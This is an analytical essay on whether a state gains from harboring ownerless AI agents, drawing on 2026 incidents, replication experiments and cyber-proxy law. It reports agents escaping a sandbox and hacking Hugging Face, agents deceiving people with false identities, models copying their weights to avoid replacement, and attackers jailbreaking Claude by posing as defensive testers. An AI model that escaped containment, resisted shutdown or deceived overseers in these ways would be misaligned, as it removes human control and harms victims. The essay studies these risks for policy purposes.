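# Whether a rival state gains from harboring AI agents it cannot command

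## What does it mean for a state to harbor AI agents that nobody commands?

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out actions on computers with little human supervision. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses nearly the same definition. An agent is built around a model that turns text into text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into commands, web requests or payments. Companies use agents to write code and answer customers, and states have begun to use them too. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty targets. People chose those targets and could call the work off.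 A commanded agent is one that a state runs itself and can direct and stop.

An ownerless agent runs itself, pays its own costs and takes orders from no person, company or state. The hardware it runs on is still in some country, the host state, whose government can hunt for the agent, leave it alone or help it. A government that knowingly lets such agents run on its territory harbors them. It might do so because the agents hack, defraud or harass its rivals, much as some governments have tolerated criminal hackers who attack only foreigners.

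As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of any state harboring ownerless agents. Whether a state would gain by it therefore has to be inferred from experiments with AI models, a series of incidents in 2026, and the history of states sheltering hackers and militants.

### What an agent needs in order to run

The model inside an agent is a file of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets through training. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and the copy works as well as the original. Some developers publish their weights, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. An agent that relies on this access stops working if the company refuses to serve it, while an agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't need a model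 company.

AI agents need compute, meaning processors and the electricity to run them. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, treats this as the one intrinsic limit on how far agents can spread, because large language models, unlike almost all other software, cost real money for every additional copy in operation. In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a mid-sized Qwen model ran on two of Nvidia's H100 data-center processors, and smaller ones ran on a single A100, an older chip. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the mid-sized model costs about $35,000 a year to run. A thousand copies would occupy 2,000 processors and, at a maximum of 700 watts each, draw up to 1.4 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average consumption of a thousand American homes. That load would be barely noticeable in a commercial data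 center but impossible to hide in an office building. There might be many more agents than copies, since one running copy can serve many agents at once.

Ordinary computer worms can run on almost any laptop or router, but a capable AI agent needs expensive machines that somebody bought, that draw power from a grid and that some government's police can reach. A government's attitude therefore matters to the agent's survival in a way that it doesn't for most malicious software. However, the agent may run far from where it does damage, and its attack may pass through hacked computers in several other countries on the way. Investigators at the victim's end see the last of those computers first, so they may have trouble finding the host state.

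### Out of bounds, but on the developer's machines

The best-known case of agents escaping control involved no host state. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate software. The agents exploited vulnerabilities in the sandbox, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hyperdimensional writes that no human had approved this or knew of it. OpenAI called the episode "unprecedented", according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).

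Throughout the break-in, the agents' weights ran on OpenAI's own compute. The agents did not copy the weights elsewhere or try to obtain other hardware. Hyperdimensional regards those as the rational steps for a system whose objective was to survive shutdown. The agents were rogue in the sense that they acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, but their owner had an off switch, meaning a reliable way to stop every copy. As a last resort, someone could have cut the power to the right machines.

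Several experts object to the word "rogue". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told ABC News that the hack was an example of negligence. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security of the sandboxes was "extremely lax". *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) calls the label an unhelpful anthropomorphism. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the incident exposed deep flaws in leading AI developers' cybersecurity practices and in the rules that govern them.

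The critics seem to be right about who was at fault. Agents that break out of a badly sealed test while pursuing the test's goal show little sign of a drive to escape, and the absence of self-copying is further evidence against one. Hugging Face suffered the intrusion either way, but the cause affects where ownerless agents would come from. If escapes result from careless engineering, the large developers can make them rarer, and deliberate release becomes a more likely origin. Hyperdimensional reports encounters with people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe.

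The July break-in was one of three major containment failures that Moody counted by early September. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for working on tasks together. From May 26, some of them edited under what looked like an administrator's name, with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike. In the third, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. These behaviors don't make an agent ownerless, but coordinating without a human go-between and passing as a person would both be useful to an ownerless agent that had to rent servers and avoid notice.

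### Copying to other machines

An agent begins to have a host in the relevant sense once its weights run on hardware its developer does not control. Air and colleagues, writing for Palisade Research, tested whether current models can reach that point. They instructed an agent to break into a second server and set up a working copy of a model there, together with its harness. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed the mid-sized Qwen model instead.

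| Model doing the work | Runs without a refusal, of all runs | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% |
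| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model declined the task. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate drops to about 15 percent and the mid-sized Qwen model's to 7 percent. The refusals may not be much of a safeguard, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less. The trend is more informative, with the rate for Anthropic's models rising from 6 to 81 percent within nine months. Developers have released stronger models since.

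In a second experiment, the researchers rented machines from three providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to a Qwen model on the Canadian machine. The model copied itself to the next machine and started the copy, which then did the same. The chain reached India in two hours and 41 minutes without further human help, and the researchers stopped it. If this had happened outside an experiment, three governments would have become hosts without knowing it.

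The researchers made replication easy by giving each target a single, easy flaw, no defenses, and the right processors. Unprotected servers with idle high-end processors are less common outside the study, and their owners are likely to notice when the processors start running at full load. The study also measured only whether the agents could replicate, since they had been told to. Air and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, both staged, on whether models would try without being told. In one, from 2025, more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. In the other, from 2024, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

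Laboratory tests show that models whose weights anyone can download are technically able to copy themselves. No publicly known agent has done so on its own initiative and kept running beyond its developer's reach. In some of the test runs, the agent downloaded its publicly available weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from its own machine. Because the weights of a competent model are free, a state that wanted to host such agents could offer them compute and safety from removal.

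### Agents that pay their own way

An agent on a hacked server lasts until the server's owner removes it. A lasting population needs an income, and the evidence for this part is the thinnest. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such an agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates resources to keep itself running, with no ongoing human participation. The agent becomes self-funded once its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, storing data and buying outside services. It can then pay for a new machine whenever it loses one. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, described the same sequence to ABC News, in which an agent runs on a cloud provider's processors, either by paying for them or by going unnoticed, and then spreads by hacking more hardware or finding money such as Bitcoin.

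Hyperdimensional expects some of these agents to do gig work on online marketplaces, where competition would drive their pay to subsistence, and others to turn to crime, where margins can be higher. The newsletter concedes that it is unclear how many agents the market would support. There might be few because operating independently is unprofitable. A host state could change that by providing cheap electricity, which lowers the income an agent needs to survive, and by ignoring fraud against foreigners, which leaves agents free to pursue the more profitable work.

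The nearest thing to a working example is Spore.fun, a cryptocurrency project that started in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how its agents hold their own digital wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep and create successor agents. Some lines of agents survived under market pressure and others died out. The project relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor in which an agent can generate cryptographic keys that nobody else can extract, including the person who deployed it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) builds its definition on this sort of technology, calling an agent sovereign when it can persist, act and control resources on infrastructure that nobody can override.

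That definition captures the lack of an owner but overstates how secure the agent is against a government. A sealed processor protects the agent's keys and memory, but officials who find the machine can still switch it off. Copies elsewhere would keep running, so the location and number of copies matter more to a host state than whether any one of them is sealed. Spore.fun's income is also fragile because it depends on people wanting to buy the tokens.

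The most discussed definition comes from *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a CNAS policy report from late October 2026 that Ben Hayum wrote with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. It has the same main title as Hu and Rong's paper. According to Hermes's *Guilty On Two Counts* (2026), a summary that an AI agent wrote for a personal blog, the report's central distinction concerns the goals of agents that run outside human control. A persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it can finish, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival without end. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) draws a similar contrast between agents that go rogue on a task and agents that never stop.

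Hermes lists seven capabilities from the CNAS report. An agent is minimally sovereign if it can keep its own model and compute running and revise its own goals. The other five capabilities, which expand that sovereignty, are acquiring resources, growing a population spread over many places, coordinating agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. The report's main claim is that such agents will be possible soon, if they are not already. As evidence, it cites the containment failures at OpenAI and several other developers in summer 2026, which it treats as warning shots from persistent agents. Hyperdimensional also says the Hugging Face incident fell short of sovereignty, although it adds that today's leading systems may already have the necessary abilities.

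An ownerless agent need not meet the CNAS standard. For example, a criminal group might set an agent to steal from foreign banks and then disband. If the agent keeps stealing and pays its own bills, it has no owner, but it still has the goal the group gave it. A government could predict that agent's behavior, at least roughly, from its record. It could not predict the behavior of an agent that revises its own goals in the same way, and a host state that had grown used to such an agent's choice of victims would have to plan for that choice to change.

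The list of capabilities also suggests that a haven might matter earlier than the debate about fully independent agents implies. A willing government can provide hosting, money and protection from shutdown, so an agent too weak to secure these for itself might still survive under shelter. Sheltered populations could therefore arise before agents can sustain themselves without a host state, although no case tests this inference.

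### From not knowing to supplying

Governments can relate to AI agents on their soil in very different ways. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, addressed a similar problem with human hackers in *Beyond Attribution*, published by the Atlantic Council in 2012. The paper proposes a spectrum of state responsibility with ten levels. It runs from attacks that a government prohibits and helps to stop, through those it ignores, encourages or supports, to those it orders or carries out with its own forces. The aim was to shift the debate from who carried out an attack to which government should answer for it. For ownerless agents, five levels are enough to describe the state's role.

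| Degree | What the government knows and does | Nearest rung on Healey's spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | Agents run on rented or hacked machines without its knowledge | None |
| Being unable to act | It knows, and lacks the skill or legal authority to find and stop the copies | Prohibited, but with inadequate means |
| Declining to act | It knows and could act, and leaves the agents alone | Ignored |
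| Refusing requests | Victims' governments ask for help, and it says no or stalls | Ignored, shading into encouraged |
| Supplying | It gives the agents hardware, power, accounts or legal cover | Shaped by state support |

A state harbors AI agents when it knows about them and is able to act against them but declines to. This is hard to judge from outside, because a government that cannot find the agents and one that has decided not to look will send the same reply to a foreign ministry. A government can also keep itself ignorant, for instance by letting cloud companies rent out processors without asking who their customers are. Once a victim has asked for help and supplied the address of a data center and evidence of what runs there, claims of ignorance become less credible, and there is a record of any refusal.

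At the other end, supplying agents with machines can look like commanding them, because officials can unplug the machines they provide. But a state commands an agent only if it can direct the agent's actions and reliably stop every copy. Controlling one data center gives it neither ability once copies exist elsewhere. A state might also hire ownerless agents for particular jobs, since Hyperdimensional predicts that some of them will sell services to people. The state could stop paying such an agent but may not be able to shut it down.

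Most of the upper categories on Healey's spectrum therefore have no counterpart here. They describe attackers whom a government coordinates or orders, or who belong to its forces, and ownerless agents by definition take no orders. The exception is the category for attacks by parts of a state's own forces that have slipped out of control. A military agent that escaped its operators and kept itself running would become ownerless on the territory of the state that built it. That government would be hosting the agent without having decided to. Admitting the loss would mean asking its rivals for help against its own weapon. Keeping quiet would amount to harboring once the government knew about the agent and could have acted.

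Many governments may also share responsibility for the agents. Hyperdimensional expects swarms to run across dozens of cloud providers, which could easily mean many countries. Each government would then host a fraction of the agents, most without knowing it, and removing the agents from one country would leave the rest running. Agents would gain little from a government's protection while they could rent machines anywhere. That protection would become valuable as other countries got better at finding and removing agents, and by then the remaining copies would be concentrated in the country that protected them.

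## What could the host gain that its own hackers and AI agents would not give it?

A government that protects ownerless agents might hope for harm to its rivals, payment for shelter, information that the agents steal, or the agents' weights, which it could copy and use itself. Because the agents take no orders, the government would have to gain each of these without commanding them. The channels listed in the table are inferences.

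| Possible gain | How it would reach the host | What the agents would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment of a rival | The rival suffers the damage directly | Attack the rival of their own accord |
| Income | Agents pay rent, fees or bribes to keep their machines | Prefer paying to moving |
| Stolen information | Agents sell it, or officials intercept it | Steal something the host wants |
| Weights | Officials copy the file from machines on their territory | Nothing |

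A benefit shouldn't count as a gain from harboring if the host could get it more cheaply or safely another way. The host's main alternative is to run AI agents that follow its orders.

### What commanded agents already do

The espionage campaign of September 2025 shows how few people a state needs to run cyberattacks with AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and assigned them to groups of Claude agents. They got past the model's safety training by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. The agents mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one attack sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for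 two to ten minutes. At ten minutes each, one person could supervise 48 such sequences in an eight-hour day.

The operators spent their time on the decisions that matter most to a state. They picked the targets, approved each move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. Anthropic also found signs that they later passed lasting access to other teams. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes overstated or invented results, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Models have improved a great deal since then.

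The campaign depended on Anthropic's servers, and the company banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. An agent with its own weights would avoid that weakness, but a state can now avoid it without giving up command. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which they combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (summarized in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

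Artex is the framework that currently gets the most attention. A Chinese engineer released it in August and later withdrew it, but copies still circulate. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that criminals and states are using it against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. The FBI says that it lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

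A state without an elite hacking service can run its own agents for little more than the cost of compute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups among those who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that AI lets attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) goes further, saying that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had. It mentions both a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits and a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations.

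### Harassment that nobody aims

The easiest gain for a host would be harassment of its rival, because it requires only what the agents might do anyway. Every fraud or break-in costs the victim money and takes up the time of its police and security services. A government that wants to drain a rival's resources could do so by leaving the agents alone.

How much of the damage falls on that rival depends on how the agents choose their victims. An agent that needs money has reason to attack any valuable system that is easy to get into, wherever it is. During security tests in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in most of these cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The attacks the NCSC described in November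 also relied on familiar weaknesses, and weaknesses such as exposed credentials can turn up in any country.

As a rough guide, suppose each country's share of the harm matches its share of world output. The United States would then suffer about a quarter of it. If the host's rival were South Korea, which accounts for less than 2 percent of world output, over 98 percent of the harm would fall elsewhere, including on the host's own trading partners. The real distribution might suit the host better, since thieves prefer rich victims, or worse, since rich countries can afford stronger defenses. A host that regards most wealthy countries as hostile would count much more of the harm as a gain than a host with a single neighboring enemy.

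The host also couldn't control when the agents attacked. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) sees this as a sign that cyberattacks are hard to coordinate with other operations, because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. Capable AI could remove that bottleneck, but only for a state that can tell its agents when to strike. Ownerless agents would attack in quiet months as well as in a crisis, and the host couldn't hold them back for the right moment or offer to stop them in return for a concession.

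Unaimed attacks might even damage the host's own operations. Today's attack frameworks are easy to detect, according to the NCSC, although future ones may be stealthier. When a victim notices a clumsy break-in, it searches its network, changes its passwords and repairs the flaws it finds. Withers notes that US intelligence agencies believe Chinese state-sponsored hackers have positioned themselves inside American infrastructure so that they can disrupt it in a major crisis. A state with such footholds would risk losing some of them whenever a stray agent prompted a search. A state with few hackers and no footholds would face almost none of this risk.

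### Rent from agents that need a home

Agents that need a safe place to run could pay the host for one. Scam compounds in Myanmar similarly pay local militias to leave them alone.

A host's leverage comes from its control of the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptocurrency and AI interact, points out that a digital wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval but doesn't make it independent of the people who run its servers. Officials can still cut the power to an agent that has money, but they could not necessarily take the money. If the agent's keys are in sealed hardware, the host might be able to destroy the agent without getting anything from it. The host would then get money only if the agent preferred paying to moving elsewhere.

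An agent's ability to move depends on how far it has developed. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a stage where an agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular server or account. A government could charge such an agent rent. At the next stage, the agent creates working copies faster than anyone removes them, so losing one server does it little harm. Shelter still helps by slowing the removal of copies, but the host has to compete with every other place where a copy could run.

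*Self-Sovereign Agent* also describes a form of taxation. Each copy keeps a private wallet for its own costs. When that wallet's balance passes a threshold, the copy sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with its developer. A state that released the agents itself could build in this rule and collect money without giving further orders. But an agent that can rewrite its own code could remove the rule.

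The host may have little to tax if competition drives agents' lawful earnings down to subsistence, as Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, expects. For an agent, subsistence means the cost of its compute and other services. If a job pays more than that, more copies can take on the same work until the margin disappears. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an early example of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running a cheap model all week at $1 an hour would cost $168. The mid-sized Qwen model, at $4 an hour, would cost more than three times what the agent earned.

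Better models might not bring agents more profit. In 2025, leading agents completed only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real commissions, and today's models are much stronger. But every copy gets the same improvement, as do the agents that companies run for themselves, so customers would probably receive most of the benefit through lower prices.

When competition removes the agents' profit, some of their revenue still goes to whoever owns the processors they need. The host could own those processors, but it could earn as much by renting them to ordinary customers. Renting to ownerless agents would appeal mainly to a state whose data centers ordinary customers avoid, for instance because of sanctions.

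The host could gain more from the agents' crimes. Ball suggests that, besides hacking and stealing, agents could search large datasets for embarrassing evidence about individuals. Ball is very unsure how much of the agents' activity would be criminal and thinks it would depend partly on the laws they face. Agents that cannot work legally would have more reason to steal. A worldwide ban on ownerless agents could therefore give a host more criminal agents, which would need its protection more than lawful ones do.

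An agent should pay no more for shelter than the extra profit it makes by being protected. Suppose a copy costs $35,000 a year to run and makes $60,000 a year from fraud. Under protection it keeps $25,000. In other countries, removals cost it $15,000 a year in lost earnings and replacement machines, which leaves it with $10,000. It would therefore pay up to $15,000 a year for shelter, and a thousand copies would bring the host at most $15 million a year.

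These figures, apart from the running cost, are invented, but they give an idea of the scale. North Korea's hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. A host would need about 133,000 such copies, running on some 267,000 high-end processors, to collect that much in rent. A few very large thefts could raise the agents' earnings far above those in the example. But a state willing to profit from theft could keep all of the proceeds by having agents it commands commit the same crimes.

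Rent of $15 million would be a small sum for most national governments but a large one for a provincial governor or militia commander. Agents might therefore find protectors in a country whose government gains nothing from hosting them.

### Secrets that the host did not ask for

In the 2025 campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value because the operators wanted intelligence. An agent that supported itself by theft would look for data it could sell, such as payment details, passwords and customer records. Plans from a foreign ministry might interest the host more, but they have fewer buyers and are often harder to reach. If an agent obtained them, it would have little reason to sell only to its host. Other governments could bid, and the victim might learn from the offer what had been stolen.

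The host could intercept the agent's data instead of buying it. It controls the building and the cables, so it can record everything that enters and leaves. Encryption would hide most of the contents, and sealed hardware would prevent officials from inspecting the agent's memory. On ordinary servers, officials could read the files directly, but they would get only what the agent happened to take and couldn't send it back for a missing document.

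Stolen material also needs checking. In the 2025 attack, Claude gave the operators detailed records of each phase, but they still had to verify its findings. A buyer of a document from an ownerless agent would have only the agent's account of where it came from, and a rival could plant false material for the agent to find.

The most useful thing for the host to buy might be access to systems that agents have already broken into. An agent that has broken into a ministry or a power company may have no way to make money from it, but the host's own hackers could take over and look for what they want. This would give the host more places to start from. It would still need its hackers, who can find many of the same openings themselves with tools like Artex.

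### Copying the weights

Many ownerless agents would have no weights worth capturing. If they run on published models, as the copies in the replication experiments did, any government can download the weights itself.

The host could gain a more capable model if an agent carries weights stolen from a leading developer or has improved itself well beyond the published model. The gap between models can be large. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations on December 1 to reassess their risk. For a state without a model this capable, a single copy of the weights could be worth more than the rent from a thousand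 agents, because the state could then run as many copies under its own command as its hardware allowed.

Officials could copy the agent's weights and leave it running, possibly without its noticing. Once they had the copy, the original would have little to offer. The state could aim its own copies at its rival, choose when to attack and keep what the copies stole. The ownerless original would compete for the same targets and might alert victims to the security flaws that both were using. A technically capable host would therefore have reason to attract agents, copy their weights and then shut down the ones it could find. Agents that foresaw this would avoid such a host, and its promises of protection would be hard to believe.

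A model run from captured weights may keep pursuing its old goal, so the state's engineers would have to test and retrain it in isolation before trusting it with anything important. OpenAI failed to isolate its own agents in July 2026, and a government with less experience might do worse.

In some cases the host couldn't take the weights at all:

- **The agent runs in sealed hardware.** A state that holds the machine can try to break the seal, but this takes specialists, and the attempt could destroy the contents.
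- **The weights are in another country.** *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes decentralized networks that sell the use of AI models by contract. An agent that buys its model's output this way may keep only its harness and its memory on the host's territory.
- **No machine in the country holds the whole file.** Spreading a swarm over many cloud providers protects it from shutdown but not from copying, since one complete set of weights is enough. An agent would have to split a single copy of its model across borders, which would slow it down.
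- **The state can't use what it takes.** A large model is of little use without the processors to run it and the engineers to retrain it.

A host in any of these positions might settle for rent from the agents and their harassment of its rivals. It would also find it hard to learn what the agents were doing.

### What ownerless agents could still add

Saving on staff is a weak reason to prefer ownerless agents. People did at most a fifth of the work in the 2025 campaign, and a state that removed them would give up its choice of targets and its power to call off an attack. The savings on compute are modest too. A thousand copies of the mid-sized Qwen model cost about $35 million a year, which most governments could afford. Growth is a better argument, because agents that reinvest their earnings could multiply beyond the number a poor state would pay to run for hacking. More agents would mean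 more harassment, but the host would have no more influence over who was targeted.

The agents' skill could add to the host's own if they ran a better model than the host could download and the host could not copy it. Both conditions might hold for a weak state that shelters agents running stolen weights in sealed hardware. Even then, the state would benefit from their skill only when they happened to attack a victim it wanted attacked or sold it something useful.

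Deniability is the gain that agents a state commands are least able to provide. Investigators may find orders, payments or target lists that connect a state to agents it runs, but a host that never instructed the agents it harbors has no such records to hide.

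## Would ownerless agents let the host deny responsibility?

A government accused of a cyberattack can deny that it ordered the attack, that it knew about it, or that it could have stopped it. Ownerless agents would help with some of these denials much more than others.

The host could truthfully say that it did not order an operation, because ownerless agents take no orders. *Revisiting plausible deniability* (Poznansky, 2022) describes a state model of deniability, in which a government denies its part in an operation. A host that only left the agents alone would have played no part in the operation.

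A host that truthfully denies controlling an agent may still not be believed. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an environment in which 17,000 people controlled about 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly ninety each. A victim that cannot find an agent's owner may reasonably suspect a hidden one. Governments also have a motive to lie, since any state could run its own agents and claim that nobody commands them. A state could make that claim without harboring any ownerless agents, as long as some exist somewhere, so deniability is a weak reason to harbor them.

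A host government's claim that it did not know about the attacks is believable at first. OpenAI failed to notice for days that its own test agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Most governments know far less about what runs on rented processors in private data centers than OpenAI knew about its own agents. Once a victim has notified the host government, it can no longer use that excuse for later attacks from the same place.

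The host government could truthfully say "we could not stop it" only about copies it can't find, since it can cut the power to any building whose address it has. Some participants in a legal workshop, described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, expected AI-enabled operations to outgrow states' capacity to keep their networks secure. But a government that uses this defense also admits that it lacks control of its own territory, which invites other states to offer help and, if that fails, to act themselves.

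### One attack, from discovery to refusal

Suppose ownerless agents running in a data center in country B break into the payroll system of a hospital group in country A and divert the staff's wages. The table shows which denials B could still make as A learns more.

| Stage | What A has | "We did not order it" | "We did not know" | "We could not stop it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Signs of an intruder | Holds | Holds | Holds |
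| Tracing | The location of the machines | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Notice | Proof that B received the address and the evidence | Holds | Holds for past attacks only | Holds while B investigates |
| Refusal | B's "no", or months of silence | Holds | Fails | Fails for the machines A named |

When A discovers an attack, it may not know what kind of attacker is responsible. Hugging Face initially blamed an "external AI agent" and suspected that a leading AI laboratory was involved because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. Hugging Face tried to analyze the intruder's logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Delays like this help B, which faces no questions in the meantime.

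Tracing the attack to B shows where the agents run, but not who is responsible for them. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such technical findings from a public accusation and from a legal finding against a state. It cites a 2015 report in which a UN group of government experts cautioned that an attack's origin on a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

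A then sends B the address, the logs and the times of the attack. If B cuts the power, it can still plausibly say that it didn't know about the attack earlier. If it refuses, it can still truthfully say that it gave no orders, but A is now accusing it of protecting the attackers. B might say that its police lack the skill to act, but A could offer to send technicians. If B turned them away, its claim that it was unable to act would be hard to maintain.

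B could also take a middle course by shutting down exactly the machines that A names, a few weeks late each time, while copies elsewhere in the country keep running. A would have to trace the agents again after every attack, and B could keep up all three denials for much longer. But the agents would keep losing machines, so they would have less reason to pay B or to stay, and protecting them better would make B's role harder to deny.

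### Whether a thin denial is worth having

The political scientist Justin Canfil argues in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) that proxies may no longer provide deniability in cyberspace. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, who study intelligence and covert action, argue in *Grey Is the New Black* (2018) that even an unconvincing denial helps, partly because it lets the victim avoid escalating.

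Recent work on cyber proxies suggests that governments still value ambiguity. In *Holding cyber proxies to account*, Hakmeh et al. (2026) find that Russia gets "calibrated deniability" from the variety of proxies linked to it, including criminals it tolerates. Leslie, who compares Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, says ambiguity is deliberately built into cyber operations. These findings are some evidence for Cormac and Aldrich's view, but they don't prove that the denials work, because states may also use proxies that are cheap or skilled.

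If Canfil is right, ownerless agents would add little to the host's ability to deny responsibility. A victim that already holds a government responsible for hackers it may not have commanded would probably also hold it responsible for agents that had no commander at all. If Cormac and Aldrich are right, ownerless agents might give the host a better excuse than any hacker group. The leaders of country A could tell their public that no government had attacked the country and leave the matter to the police.

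Both arguments could hold, but for attacks of different severity. After a theft of wages, A's leaders may welcome a reason not to confront B. If agents disabled the hospitals and patients died, the same leaders would face questions about who let it happen, and "nobody ordered it" would be a poor answer. The victim decides whether to accept a weak denial, so a host can't count on one working after a severe attack, when it would need it most.

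Ownerless agents would also give a victim state less reason to pretend to believe a host's flimsy denial. A victim that goes along with a denial may expect the host to restrain its hackers in return, but a host could not promise to restrain agents that take no orders. A worse attack might follow the next day, so the victim's leaders would probably lose patience sooner than they would with human proxies.

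### When an attack counts as the host's own act

A host could be legally responsible for the agents' attack itself or for failing to prevent it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on attributing conduct to states in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Chen and colleagues report that states and courts widely treat these rules as binding.

Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over US support for the Contra rebels. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) recounts that even financing, organizing and equipping such a force, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole did not meet the court's test of "effective control".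 Chen and colleagues write that, by this standard, a state isn't responsible for what hackers do merely because it harbors them or gives them money and tools.

Some lawyers prefer a looser test, "overall control", which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied to organized armed groups. It requires the state both to support the group and to help organize or plan its activities. Supplying ownerless agents with processors would count as support, but not as helping to organize or plan what they do. The wording of Article 8 is another obstacle to holding the host responsible, since it covers a "person or group of persons" and an AI agent is neither.

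Under Article 11, a state is responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Chen and colleagues explain that the adoption must be clear and explicit and come from the highest level of government, and that approving of an attack or benefiting from it isn't enough. A host could therefore benefit from the harassment of its rival but would be unwise to take credit for it. They also mention a suggestion that a state may adopt an operation by using its own cyber forces to protect the operation from attempts to stop it. If B's military hackers defended the agents' data center against A, B might become responsible for an attack it didn't order.

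A state that had built and lost the agents would be in a worse legal position. Under Article 4, the acts of a state's own organs, such as its armed forces, are acts of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that this is the right rule for an autonomous system fielded by a military cyber command, whoever or whatever carried out the action. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, similarly argues that a state that chooses to deploy AI cyber tools takes on responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, which can include uncontrolled spread. Marques's example is Stuxnet, malware that reportedly targeted specific industrial control systems but spread beyond them.

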